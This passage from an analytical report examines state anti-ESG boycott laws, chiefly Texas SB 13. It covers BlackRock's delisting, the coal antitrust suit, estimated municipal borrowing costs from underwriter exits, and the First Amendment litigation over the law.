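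Those figures make it hard to argue that BlackRock refused to own oil companies, but they are weaker evidence of its intentions, because a fund that tracks a stock index buys whatever is in the index. Hegar's complaint was partly about BlackRock's influence over other companies. Its chief executive, Larry Fink, had used the firm's position to press them to cut emissions, and the firm had a target of investing at least 75 percent of its assets in issuers with science-based climate goals by 2030, according to S&P Global.

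Fox 7 Austin's *Judge blocks Texas law prohibiting state investment in anti-fossil fuel companies* puts BlackRock's loss from the Texas law at $8.5 billion. The figure presumably refers to money BlackRock no longer manages, and its lost income would be the much smaller fee on that money. The company now manages more than $15 trillion, so $8.5 billion is less than 0.1 percent of the total. The listing may have hurt BlackRock more as a signal to other Republican states and to private clients.

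Texas Comptroller Glenn Hegar removed BlackRock from the state's list on June 3, 2025. The company had stepped back from full participation in Climate Action 100+ and left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. It had also "dramatically reduced" the number of its funds that prohibit investment in oil and gas, according to the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Texas Comptroller Glenn Hegar Announces Update to List of Financial Companies* (2025). The number of listed funds from all managers fell from 350 to about 332.

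In the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Comptroller Glenn Hegar’s Statement Following Today’s Update to List of Financial Companies* (2025), Hegar called BlackRock's removal from the list a "meaningful victory." He also praised the company for acknowledging the costs of limiting oil and gas investment and supporting a new Texas stock exchange, though he said the exchange had no bearing on his decision. He gave no figure for any increase in BlackRock's energy holdings. The company had claimed all along that these were large, so it apparently got off the list by changing its memberships, some of its products and how it talked about energy.

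BlackRock's relations with Texas have since warmed. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that Fink joined Abbott at a technical college in Waco in May 2026 to announce a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in electrical trades. According to Bernd, BlackRock is also putting money into Texas data centers and the gas plants that power them, and has about $500 billion invested in the state's publicly traded companies. BlackRock would need electricians, gas and friendly officials for these plans even if Texas had never published a list.

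Kentucky still listed BlackRock in January 2026, seven months after Texas removed the firm from its own list. Of the 11 firms Kentucky originally listed, only JPMorgan was absent from the Kentucky State Treasurer's *Restricted Financial Institutions List* (2026).

### The antitrust suit over coal

Asset managers also face a lawsuit that could cost them far more than losing a state contract. In 2024 Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest American managers of index funds. The states allege that the firms used their combined shareholdings in coal companies to press for lower production, and that this raised energy prices. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the suit, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026).

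The antitrust theory depends on the asset managers owning stakes in competing coal companies. A coal company that cuts production by itself loses sales to its rivals, but an investor with a stake in all of them could gain if they all cut production and the price rose. The restricted lists under the boycott laws portray the asset managers as harming energy companies, while the antitrust suit accuses them of harming electricity customers by a method that could have made coal companies more profitable.

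The managers deny that they acted together or directly sought to limit coal output. *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit* (Perera, 2026) reports that the two firms also told the court the alleged harm is too remote, because any effect of their investments on household power bills would pass through "multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties". That seems a serious difficulty for the states, which would have to separate the managers' influence from everything else that affects coal output and electricity prices.

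Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million. It promised not to direct companies' business strategies, threaten to sell their shares to influence them, nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals. It will also offer investors a choice about how to vote, in funds that hold at least half of its US equity fund assets, and give the states documents and witnesses for the remaining case. Vanguard admitted no wrongdoing and wanted to avoid legal fees and a distraction, according to a news report reposted in Instapundit's *DON’T MESS WITH TEXAS*. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that the states' theory is right, but its terms restrict Vanguard's conduct more directly than any restricted list has.

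A federal judge narrowed the case against BlackRock and State Street in a ruling reported on November 2, 2026, but allowed Iowa and Nebraska to continue with claims on behalf of their residents who buy electricity, according to Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*. Texas, which leads the suit, may soon lose interest in it, though the other states could carry on without Texas. The Texas attorney general's office is passing from a Republican to a Democrat, according to Nguyen (2026), in *DOJ plans to take over Texas’ Planned Parenthood lawsuit*.

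### Whether the lists changed what firms do

J.P. Morgan Asset Management and State Street Global Advisors announced on February 15, 2024 that they would leave Climate Action 100+, and Hegar welcomed the news. State Street, however, attributed its decision to the group's new requirements, which it said were "not consistent with our independent approach to proxy voting", according to the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Texas Comptroller Glenn Hegar’s Statement on Financial Companies Withdrawing from Climate Change* (2024).

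Texas had used alliance membership to identify firms it suspected of shunning fossil fuels, so a firm could easily look less suspect by leaving an alliance, without making a new loan or buying oil shares. The departures show that firms wanted to avoid the label or some other drawback of membership, but they show very little about how much capital reached energy companies.

The best evidence of a change in lending rules is U.S. Bancorp's decision to drop its restrictions on coal and pipelines, but the bank disputes the timing. West Virginia's current treasurer, Larry Pack, doubts that much has changed elsewhere. He said in the West Virginia State Treasurer's *Treasurer Pack Adds Santander Bank to Restricted Financial Institutions List* (2025) that financial firms had abandoned the language of ESG but that many "carry out the same practices". Pack has a reason to say this, since the list would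 be unnecessary if firms had changed their practices. Still, his account is hard to reconcile with Hegar's claim of victory five months earlier.

A proper test would compare lending to fossil fuel companies by banks on state lists with lending by similar banks on no state's list, before and after 2022, using actual loans rather than lending policies. For asset managers, it would also have to remove the effect of share prices, because the value of an index fund's oil holdings rises with share prices even if the manager buys nothing.

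Several other factors could explain the retreat from climate alliances. High energy prices make oil and gas more attractive to any investor. Pack himself linked the change in language to Donald Trump's election. Antitrust risk is a particularly good explanation for leaving an alliance, because a shared pledge can look like an agreement among competitors. Kelley Drye notes that several states have investigated financial firms' joint climate commitments. State Street's emphasis on its independence is consistent with concern about that risk.

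The European banks and asset managers still on the Texas list probably have less state business to lose than BlackRock did, but they also have less to fear from Washington and more customers who expect a climate policy. Their continued presence on the list therefore doesn't show how much the lists influenced firms. The lists probably hastened some departures, above all that of BlackRock, which had a clear commercial interest in Texas. The case that the lists increased funding for oil, gas or coal is much weaker.

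### Protecting revenue and pensions

The treasurers' argument about public revenue is strongest in West Virginia. Coal, oil and gas companies paid the state nearly $769 million in severance (extraction) taxes in the fiscal year before the first list, or 13 percent of its general revenue. Moore argued that a bank whose policies weaken the industry has a conflict of interest when it handles the taxes the industry pays. A state can reasonably prefer a bank that supports its economy, and Moore's list put no pension money at risk. But the list protects the tax base only if it leads banks to finance more production or keeps them from financing less.

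The pension argument is weaker. When Hegar added HSBC to the Texas list in March 2023, he said that retirees expected their money to be invested for "returns over progressive social and political agendas", according to the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts (2023). Russ argued that avoiding oil and gas leaves a fund less diversified, with more risk and possibly lower returns. Both arguments have the same weakness as Birdwell's case for the Texas law, since states also use the lists to get pension funds to act for political reasons. Barring large managers also reduces a fund's choices, which further weakens Russ's argument.

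Kentucky's treasurer made an argument about jobs, since the energy sector accounts for nearly 8 percent of the state's employment. Her spokesman, Matt Frey, told S&P Global that he knew of no financial analysis of the effects of moving away from the large American banks on the list.

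## What the Texas laws did to municipal borrowing costs

Texas offers the best evidence of what it costs a state to push large banks out of public finance. Five big underwriters stopped bidding for government bonds there in September 2021, when SB 13 and the companion firearms law took effect. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (2023), by Daniel Garrett of the Wharton School and Ivan Ivanov of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimates that the exits added $300 million to $500 million in interest on the $31.8 billion that Texas governments borrowed over the next eight months. The evidence that the exits raised interest rates is good, but the dollar figure is much less certain. At least three of the five banks were back in the market during 2022.

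### How a government sells a bond

When a city or school district needs money for a building, it usually sells bonds, which pay investors interest for years and then return their money. American state and local governments owe about $4 trillion on these bonds, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Texas Tax*, and Texas governments borrow about $50 billion a year. A government selling bonds hires a law firm to check that they are legal and usually a financial adviser to guide the sale. It then sells the whole issue to an underwriter, by auction or by negotiation.

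In an auction, the government sets the size of the bond and the repayment schedule in advance, and underwriters submit sealed bids. Each bid is a yield, the overall annual interest rate the government would pay, and the lowest bid wins. When the city of Richmond, Texas, held an auction, it received five bids, and Baker Group won with 2.3854 percent.

In a negotiated sale, the government chooses an underwriter early and works out the terms and price with it. This gives the underwriter time to find out what investors want, which is useful when the market is unsettled. The government gives up the competitive pressure of sealed bids, although it can ask several banks for proposals before choosing one.

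Fewer bidders can raise the interest rate in two ways. First, underwriters differ in their guesses about what investors will pay, so the lowest of seven bids tends to be lower than the lowest of three. Second, a bank that bids a higher yield earns more if it wins but is more likely to lose to a rival. That risk shrinks when rivals leave, which gives the remaining banks reason to bid higher yields. Losing one bidder should therefore raise rates less for a government that normally attracts many bidders than for one that normally attracts three.

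### Five underwriters leave Texas

The five were Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity Capital Markets. Garrett and Ivanov looked for underwriters that had been active in Texas, had not filed a letter of compliance with the attorney general, and did no business in the state from September 2021. They counted only firms that kept underwriting in other states, to exclude any that had left the business altogether. They already suspected the four banks but identified Fidelity only from the data.

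Before 2021, these five firms underwrote about 35 percent of Texas municipal debt by value and submitted just over a quarter of the bids. Both shares fell to zero in September 2021. Another 57 underwriters remained, many of them national, but the five had handled much larger bonds, averaging $135 million compared with $21 million for the rest.

The firearms law, SB 19, probably caused more of these exits than the energy law did. All four banks had adopted policies in 2018 that limited their dealings with gun sellers, and Garrett and Ivanov describe them as targets of SB 19 in particular. JPMorgan later told the comptroller that it didn't boycott energy companies. The study's cost estimate therefore reflects the combined effect of both laws, not the energy law alone. The comptroller's restricted list didn't cause the exits, since he first published it almost a year later.

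### Comparing governments that had used the banks with those that hadn't

Governments tend to return to the same underwriters, so Garrett and Ivanov compared Texas issuers by how much they had used the five banks in the past. A simple comparison of Texas bonds before and after September 2021 would prove very little, because interest rates change constantly. Mesquite's school district, east of Dallas, sold no bonds through the five banks between 2007 and 2016, while Pflugerville's, north of Austin, sold about 70 percent of its bonds, by value, through them. A general rise in rates would raise both districts' costs, but if the exits themselves did harm, Pflugerville's costs should have risen relative to Mesquite's.

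The researchers took details of bonds from Mergent, a commercial database, and the bids from *The Bond Buyer*, a trade newspaper. They studied bonds sold from January 2017 to April 2022, of which about 9,500 came from Texas and 67,000 from other states. They measured each government's reliance on the banks over the previous decade, so no government could have changed its score in response to the laws. Their basic equation is:

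yⱼᵢₜ = λ (Shareᵢ × Afterₜ) + ψᵢ + φₜ + δₘ + εⱼᵢₜ

Here *y* is the outcome for bond *j*, sold by government *i* on date *t*, such as its yield or whether the government negotiated the sale. *Share* is the fraction of the government's earlier borrowing that went through the five banks. *After* is one from September 2021 and zero before. The equation controls for lasting differences between governments (ψ), anything that affected all bonds sold at a given time (φ), and differences between bonds that take more or less time to repay (δ). The researchers also controlled for the size of the bond. The unexplained remainder is ε. The researchers wanted to estimate λ, the extra change after September 2021 for governments that had relied more heavily on the banks.

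This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups' yields would have moved together without the laws. Nobody can check that directly, but the yields of heavily reliant and non-reliant governments tracked each other from 2017 until the laws took effect, even during the pandemic.

A second version of the equation added bonds from every other state. If investors had lost interest in the sort of large city that uses JPMorgan, borrowing costs would also have risen for similar cities in Ohio and Georgia, and this version would subtract that increase from the increase in Texas. It can also remove the effect of anything that hit all Texas borrowers in a particular month.

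### Fewer bids and higher yields

The auctions provide the most direct evidence of how the exits affected competition. Reliance here is the share of a government's bids that had come from the five banks. For each additional 9 percentage points of reliance, a government received about 0.8 fewer bids after the exits, and the winning yield rose by 3.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The remaining bids also varied more, as is typical when there is less competition. Excluding the pandemic months increased the first two effects to about 1.5 fewer bids and 6.1 basis points.

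Governments that had relied on the banks for more than half of their borrowing became 23 percentage points more likely to negotiate bond sales instead of holding auctions. This increase almost disappeared in a comparison within Texas that let the effect of a bond's size vary from month to month. Garrett and Ivanov argue that this control hides part of the real effect, because the affected governments may also have sold smaller bonds. The increase remains in the comparison with other states.

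Their estimates for yields are more consistent, and they cover auctions and negotiated sales together.

| Comparison | Difference in past reliance on the five banks | Rise in yield, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Within Texas | 19 percentage points | 8.3 |
| Within Texas | At least half of borrowing, against less than half | 38.1 |
| Texas and other states | 24 percentage points | 10.7 |
| Texas and other states | At least half, against less than half | 29.6 to 40.7 |
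| Within Texas, weighted to make the groups alike | At least half, against none | 27.4 |

The average Texas bond sold in those eight months yielded 2 percent, so a rise of 38 basis points increased interest costs by about 19 percent for the most reliant governments.

The researchers attribute most of the increase to weaker competition. They calculated that the switch to negotiated sales, which some studies find more expensive, could explain up to 15 percent of the increase. The change in underwriters explained another 2 percent. The remaining underwriters could have charged more, but the evidence for this is indirect. Underwriters that bought bonds too cheaply should have resold them to investors at unusually large profits over the next 30 days, but Garrett and Ivanov found no significant increase in those profits. They had reported one in an earlier version of the paper (Garrett and Ivanov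 2022). The remaining underwriters may also have been short of staff or unfamiliar with their new clients.

The five banks also gave up about $54 million in revenue by leaving, assuming typical fees. Their lost profit would have been smaller because they avoided the cost of doing the work. A second method, based on underwriters' margins in auctions, puts the loss at up to $95 million. On these figures, the laws cost Texas governments at least three times as much as they cost the banks they were meant to pressure.

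### From basis points to dollars

On a $50 million bond issue, each basis point adds $5,000 a year in interest. For a school district that had sold most of its earlier bonds through the five banks, a rise of 38 basis points would add $190,000 in the first year, and the annual cost would fall as the district repaid the debt.

To put a value on the whole loss, the researchers multiplied the rise in yield by the bond's duration, a measure of how long investors wait on average for their money. Texas bonds have an average duration of about 11 years if governments keep them until they mature, and 6.2 years if governments repay them at the earliest date allowed. For the district, that gives:

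- $50 million × 0.0038 × 11 = about $2.1 million
- $50 million × 0.0038 × 6.2 = about $1.2 million

This is roughly the extra money that the district could have raised up front, for the same repayments, if the banks had stayed.

The statewide figure is calculated the same way. Texas governments had relied on the five banks for 31.9 percent of their borrowing, weighted by bond size. In the comparison with other states, borrowing costs rose 10.7 basis points for every 23.7 percentage points of reliance, so the average dollar borrowed cost 14.4 basis points more. On $31.8 billion of borrowing, that is about $46 million a year at first. Over the life of the bonds, the total is $504 million with the longer duration and $284 million with the shorter one.

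In 2022 the same researchers put the range at $303 million to $532 million, which is the range given in Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here's What It Cost*. The estimate later fell slightly because Mergent updated its records. The *Journal of Finance* has accepted the paper, according to Garrett (2026).

Garrett and Ivanov also estimate that taxpayers would have paid an extra $416 million a year if the higher rates had lasted long enough to apply to all $289 billion of Texas public debt. An earlier version of their paper put this at $445 million. They include the figure to show the scale of a permanent increase, but the actual increase was temporary.

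The published range is also too narrow, because it reflects only uncertainty about when governments will repay their bonds. The estimate of 10.7 basis points has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 20, so the same calculation could put the cost anywhere from $50 million to $900 million. The estimate depends on the choice of controls as well. A simpler comparison with other states gives 6.5 basis points, which is too small to distinguish from chance and would cut the cost to between about $170 million and $310 million.

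The central estimate may be too high because it assumes that yields rose in proportion to reliance on the five banks for borrowers of every size. Large borrowers account for most of the debt, and they should have coped better with losing a few bidders because their auctions were already crowded. The estimate may also be too low. In one version of the comparison, even governments with little history with the five banks paid about 5 basis points more than similar governments elsewhere. If the banks' exits caused that difference, the estimate leaves it out. However, the difference was smaller in other versions and could easily have been due to chance.

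### Whether something else raised the costs

The Texas comptroller responds to estimates like these by saying, correctly, that many factors affect borrowing costs. That would be a strong objection to a study that compared Texas interest rates before and after the laws, but it is much weaker here because this study already accounts for national interest rates, the Texas economy and anything that hurt big-city borrowers across the country.

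Garrett and Ivanov tested several other explanations. They repeated the analysis with false start dates for the laws in September of 2018, 2019 or 2020 and found no comparable rise in yields, which makes a seasonal pattern unlikely. They also excluded bonds guaranteed by Texas or other states, in case something unusual had happened to state-backed school debt, and the effect grew to 13 basis points. When they compared Texas only with states that tax municipal bonds similarly, the effect was about 11 basis points.

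The comptroller can be right only if some other factor began around September 2021, in Texas but not elsewhere, and affected governments in proportion to how much business they had done with five particular banks years earlier. This isn't impossible, since eight months is a short period and none of the three quarterly estimates of the effect on yields was statistically significant by itself. But the comptroller would need to name the factor, and I can't think of a likely one.

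### Other studies, and the banks' return

The Texas Association of Business, which represents employers, published its own study in March 2024. TXP, an Austin consultancy, conducted it using figures from the Texas Bond Review Board, the state agency that tracks public debt. The board restated those figures in May, and the American Energy Institute, a Texas group that defends the laws, called the findings faulty as a result, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Texas and Oklahoma Anti-ESG Laws Defended Amid Attacks* (2024). The study needs to be redone with the restated figures before anyone relies on it. The criticism doesn't apply to Garrett and Ivanov, who took their data from Mergent and *The Bond Buyer*.

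The economists Roach and Burdina studied what local governments in Oklahoma pay to borrow when the state bars them from using banks with ESG policies. Backer discusses their research in *Cutting off the fiscal nose* and asks whether the Oklahoma law is simply ESG with a different ideology. The law's effect is harder to isolate in Oklahoma than in Texas because Oklahoma has a smaller bond market and its list of banned firms soon changed.

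Three advocacy groups, the Sunrise Project, As You Sow and Ceres, suggested in a January 2023 study that such laws could cost taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars. Energy Monitor reports that the study built on Garrett and Ivanov's work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The evidence does not establish how long the damage lasted. Citigroup began bidding on a few Texas bonds again in November 2021, and in April 2022 it underwrote a $1.2 billion bond for Dallas/Fort Worth International Airport. JPMorgan filed a letter of compliance on May 13, 2022, after which it and Fidelity reappeared as underwriters. The banks' combined share of bidding returned to its recent range but stayed below the long-run average.

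Garrett and Ivanov ended their data in April 2022 because Texas began questioning other underwriters in May, and some of these seemed to leave the market for weeks at a time. After that, past reliance on the original five no longer showed which governments were affected. They mention the "dissipation" of the short-run effects in an appendix, but they don't estimate how quickly yields fell. In a blog post for an investor network, they add that they can't establish whether the banks or the state gave way. The governments that borrowed during those eight months are still paying the higher rates, at least until they can refinance.

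The banks' return was also incomplete. Citigroup left the municipal bond business in 2023, and Texas barred Barclays soon afterward as a "fossil fuel boycotter", according to ImpactAlpha's *Red state bans on ESG-aligned underwriters raise costs for muni issuers*. A market that has adjusted to losing five banks may handle one more departure easily, so the 2021 estimate is a poor guide to the cost of later bans.

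### Who paid, and why it changed so little

Taxpayers and users of public services paid the governments' added borrowing costs. Large borrowers were the most exposed. El Paso had sold 64 percent of its earlier debt through the five banks, and the state of Texas had sold more than 60 percent.

Justin Marlowe, who directs the Center for Municipal Finance at the University of Chicago, told ImpactAlpha that the costs fall mostly on Democratic areas such as Houston and Austin, which issue bonds more often, rather than on the constituents of the legislators who pass these laws. He has a point about the cities, but all Texans pay for the state's own debt. His other explanation, that the cost to any one municipality is fairly low, is more convincing. Even the hypothetical $416 million a year would have been about 0.16 percent of state and local spending in Texas. A school board would have trouble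 noticing its share, since market rates were moving at the same time and the added cost isn't itemized.

City officials mostly kept quiet. Marlowe said they were working on their relations with investors instead of complaining to legislators. Pension funds were more willing to object, perhaps because they could point to much larger sums. In an article hosted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schulp cites funds' estimates of what anti-ESG measures would cost them, including $6 billion over ten years in Texas.

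Some conservatives turned against anti-ESG laws. Curbelo, a former Republican congressman, and Sepp, the president of the National Taxpayers Union, argued in 2024 that governments should neither require ESG investing nor ban it. Schulp doubts that the laws help the industries they are meant to protect. Garrett and Ivanov couldn't rule out that the laws brought more capital to oil or gun companies, but they knew of no evidence that this had happened.

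Texas kept both laws anyway, and Marlowe still considered opposition to ESG a winning strategy for legislators in Republican states. Enthusiasm for new laws may have cooled since then. Only 10 of the 106 anti-ESG bills in state legislatures in 2025 passed, according to figures from the consultancy Pleiades Strategy in CleanTechnica's *Anti-ESG Policy Is Actually One More Way To Fund Fossil Fuels* (2025). Borrowing costs may have contributed, but most bills fail in any year, and the states most eager for such laws already had them by 2025.

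## Whether anti-boycott laws survive in court

Higher borrowing costs didn't persuade Texas legislators to repeal SB 13, but a lawsuit may still end it. The main question is whether a company that refuses to deal with an industry is expressing an opinion or making an ordinary business decision. The First Amendment usually bars a state from withholding a contract to punish an opinion, but the state has much more freedom to penalize business decisions. A federal appeals court heard arguments over SB 13 on November 5, 2026, and no ruling had been reported by late that month.

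### Two precedents on boycotts

In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, boycotted white-owned stores to press merchants and local officials for racial equality. The merchants sued for lost earnings and won in the state courts. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). It held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott, so the participants didn't have to pay for losses those parts caused.

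States rely instead on *Arkansas Times v. Waldrip*. Courthouse News reports that Arkansas law required the *Arkansas Times*, a newspaper, to certify in a 2018 advertising contract with a public college that it wasn't boycotting Israel, and the paper refused. In 2022 the full Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arkansas and six other states, upheld the law. The judges reasoned that the paper could still criticize Israel as much as it liked, and that its buying decisions weren't expressive in themselves because nobody could tell the reason for them unless the paper explained it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

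The two decisions are hard to reconcile. The merchants in Mississippi lost money because people didn't shop, and a decision not to shop is also invisible until someone explains it, yet the Supreme Court barred the damages. One possible distinction is that *Claiborne* protects a refusal to buy when it is part of a public campaign for political change, which a company's purchasing policy usually isn't. On that reading, a bank has a weak claim to protection if it quietly turns down a coal loan, and a better one if it does so as a member of a climate alliance and says so publicly. Most of the firms Texas listed fit the second description.

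### The ruling against SB 13

The American Sustainable Business Council, whose members include more than 200,000 businesses, sued the Texas comptroller and attorney general in 2024. Two members, Etho Capital and Our Sphere, advocate against reliance on fossil fuels and had funds on the restricted list. Etho had joined a climate strike in 2019, and Our Sphere took part in a "Virtual March to Retire Big Oil" in 2024. They argued that the law made them choose between their advocacy and competing for the state's investments, and that they didn't know how to get off the list.

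In *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026), Judge Alan Albright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, a Trump appointee, ruled for the council on February 4. He decided three of the council's five claims and barred the state from enforcing either part of the law.

Albright's first ground was overbreadth. A law is overbroad if it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses, and a court can then block all enforcement, even against people the state could lawfully punish. Texas argued that SB 13 covers only commercial conduct. Albright disagreed because the law's definition of a boycott includes "any action" intended to penalize an energy company. Taken literally, that phrase could cover giving a speech about the risks of fossil fuels or joining a group that opposes them.

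The judge is right about the literal meaning, but he spent only one sentence on the comparison with the law's legitimate uses. The law firm Jones Day, in *Federal Court Finds Texas Energy Anti-Boycott Statute Unconstitutional* (2026), thinks the appeals court may find the ruling too sweeping for that reason. A court could also read the phrase more narrowly. "Any action" ends a list that begins with refusing to deal and terminating business, so it could mean other commercial actions of the same kind. The Eighth Circuit read the Arkansas law to cover only economic decisions.

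Albright's other ground, vagueness, applied only to the divestment part. A law is too vague if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it gives officials no clear standard. Limiting commercial relations, for example, could mean ending business, refusing new business or doing less of it. As evidence of arbitrary enforcement, Albright cited the unexplained rejections of firms' business reasons and the comptroller's public statement that firms could get off the list by leaving certain associations.

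Albright added that it was difficult to imagine conduct that neither served an ordinary business purpose nor was protected expression. But a bank whose directors dislike oil companies could refuse them loans without telling anyone why. It would have no business reason and, on the Eighth Circuit's view, would not have expressed anything. Jones Day also notes that courts rarely strike down civil laws for vagueness. Courts demand more precision when a law restricts speech, so Albright's vagueness ruling is weaker if he was wrong that this law restricts protected speech.

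The evidence about enforcement might support a narrower ruling that leaves the law in place but forbids the comptroller to treat memberships and advocacy as boycotts. Texas would then lose the method it used to find most of its suspected boycotters.

The council could also lose without a ruling on its free-speech claim. No member had lost a public contract over SB 13, so Albright relied on a rule that lets people challenge an overbroad restriction on expression before it harms them. Two other federal judges in Texas had ruled against the state's Israel-boycott law, which has the same "any action" clause. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, threw out both rulings on jurisdictional grounds.

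### Spending or speech

Texas asked Albright to suspend his ruling during the appeal, and he refused in April. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock*, the state argued that Albright had treated SB 13 as a regulation of private conduct when Texas was acting as a market participant, like any other customer or investor. The Fifth Circuit granted the request on May 29. The attorney general's office indicated on June 3 that it would resume enforcement, according to Latham & Watkins.

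The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Two judges appointed by Democratic presidents joined it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026). They may have thought that Texas was likely to win, that it was likely to win on jurisdiction, or only that the law would do little harm for a few more months. They didn't join the concurring opinion by the third judge, James Ho, which makes the best case for the states.

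Ho wrote in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, published on FindLaw, that SB 13 is "about spending, not speech". He reasoned that taxpayers expect officials to care how their money is used, and that officials may "boycott those who boycott others". If refusing to deal with someone were protected speech, he argued, federal civil rights statutes that forbid recipients of public money to discriminate would be in danger too. The Liberty Justice Center, a legal group that filed a brief supporting Texas, adds that governments have had broad discretion over public money since the founding era, and that Texas shouldn't have to hold a financial interest in undermining its own economy.

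The civil rights comparison poses a serious problem for the council. Employment law also depends on motive. An employer may reject an applicant for poor qualifications but not for race, and few people conclude that the law punishes thought. An exception for business purposes therefore doesn't by itself prove that anti-boycott laws are aimed at opinions, as opponents of these laws sometimes reply. Gadeir Abbas, a lawyer who challenged Texas's Israel law, made that argument to the Fifth Circuit, saying the state "gave the game away" by excusing boycotts with an ordinary business purpose.

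*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) limits the argument about public spending. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for their speech. Texas can therefore win only if SB 13 is about business decisions rather than speech. Ho described it as a law against funds that "refuse to invest in energy companies", and his argument defends that law much better than it defends the way Texas enforced SB 13. The comptroller had listed BlackRock despite its large energy holdings, and removed the firm after it withdrew from climate groups.

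### The pending appeal and the new officials

At the November argument, the judges pressed Texas to explain how the law was constitutional and remarked that there "seems to be an arbitrariness" in it, according to Brewer (2026). Questions from the bench are a poor guide to how judges will vote. If the remark reflects their thinking, Texas may be more likely to lose on vagueness than the May order suggested.

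A ruling against Texas on the speech question would conflict with the Eighth Circuit's decision and give the Supreme Court a reason to take the case. A ruling based only on vagueness might not, and legislators could try to fix the law.

Two days before the argument, Texans elected Democrats to both offices defending SB 13. Sarah Eckhardt will become comptroller and Nathan Johnson attorney general in January 2027, according to *Historic Democratic Sweep in Texas Statewide Elections Ends Decades of GOP Dominance* (Kauffman, 2026). It is unclear whether either will defend the law. Johnson could try to withdraw the appeal, which would restore Albright's injunction, though supporters of the law might ask to defend it in his place. Eckhardt could interpret "boycott" narrowly and shorten the list, but a later comptroller could lengthen it again.

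Repeal looks unlikely, because Republicans kept the state Senate, though Democrats were poised to take the House, according to Texas Public Radio's *Meet the 18 Democrats who swept into Texas’ statewide leadership* (2026). If the Fifth Circuit rules for Texas before January, the ruling will also protect similar laws in Louisiana and Mississippi, regardless of what Texas's new officials want.

### Oklahoma and Missouri

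Oklahoma's law against energy boycotts has fared worse. A state judge blocked it in 2024, relying on the Oklahoma constitution, so the ruling has limited relevance elsewhere, according to Duckworth and colleagues. In April 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court struck down the law as applied to the Oklahoma Public Employees Retirement System, according to Wilson. That decision doesn't settle whether the state may deny ordinary contracts to listed banks. But to the extent that the Oklahoma rulings rest on the state constitution, a federal victory for Texas wouldn't undo them.

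Wilson also counts Missouri among the states whose copies of SB 13 are "already falling", because a federal court permanently blocked the state's ESG disclosure rules for brokers in August 2024. Those rules aren't really a copy of SB 13, because they governed what brokers must tell private clients, while SB 13 governs where Texas puts its own money. Missouri therefore couldn't defend them as a choice of its own contractors. They were also easier to challenge as preempted, or displaced by federal law, because federal law already regulates brokers. Missouri's defeat is therefore weak evidence about how a court would treat a restricted list.

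### Laws on proxy advisers

Proxy advisers tell pension funds and other shareholders how to vote at companies' annual meetings. Several states have tried to regulate this advice, some with bills similar to a model promoted by the nonprofit Consumers Defense. The advisers have done well in court so far. Public Radio Tulsa reports that a federal judge in Waco put the Texas law on hold in August 2025, and federal judges in Kansas and Indiana temporarily blocked similar laws in June 2026. The Texas judge was again Albright (Grogan-Fenn 2026, *Texas SB 13 Struck Down*).

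Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the largest advisers, then sued over Oklahoma's House Bill 4429 and asked for an injunction before the law takes effect on November 1, 2026. According to ISS, the law requires a written financial analysis when an adviser recommends voting against a company's management, but not when it recommends voting with management. ISS argues that many votes involve judgments that nobody can sensibly put into figures. It also objects that the law leaves out company boards, charities and others who give voting advice. Oklahoma House Speaker Kyle Hilbert replied that ISS's opposition only confirmed the need for transparency.

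States have a harder case defending proxy adviser laws than anti-boycott laws. Proxy advisers sell advice, so states can't easily argue that they are regulating conduct and not speech. They can describe the laws as consumer protection, and courts do let states require businesses to disclose plain facts. But Oklahoma requires a financial analysis only when an adviser opposes management, which makes that description less convincing. If clients need the analysis to judge a recommendation, they need it just as much when the adviser agrees with management.

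ISS also says it tailors its advice to its clients' preferences, including those of clients skeptical of ESG. The investment board of Oklahoma's tobacco settlement trust already uses the framework behind ISS's policy for such clients. Both points weaken the claim that advisers impose a single political agenda on their customers, though they don't decide the constitutional question.

The judges in Texas, Kansas and Indiana blocked the laws only while the cases continue, so the states can still win at a later stage or on appeal.

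### Drafting a law that would stand

*Texas Fossil Fuels Ruling May Be a Step Back for 'Anti-ESG' Laws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), a lawyer's analysis, concludes that such laws must be narrow and clear wherever they might affect opinions on public matters. Many don't meet that standard. Grogan-Fenn notes that other states also rely on open-ended terms such as "boycott" and "non-financial factors". The rulings and arguments so far suggest the following differences.

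| Feature | More likely to stand | Less likely to stand |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Refusing or ending business | "Any action" intended to penalize |
| Evidence | Rejected loans, written lending rules | Climate pledges, memberships, advocacy |
| Business exception | A clear definition, and officials who explain their decisions | No definition and no explanation |
| State's role | Choosing its own banks and investments | Regulating advice or sales between private parties |
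| Disclosure duty | The same for all advice | Only for advice against management |

Texas's firearms law, SB 19, already has some of the legally safer features. It has no restricted list, and its "based solely on" test is close to the language of civil rights law. West Virginia's treasurer also took a fairly defensible approach when he looked for banks with written rules against coal lending.

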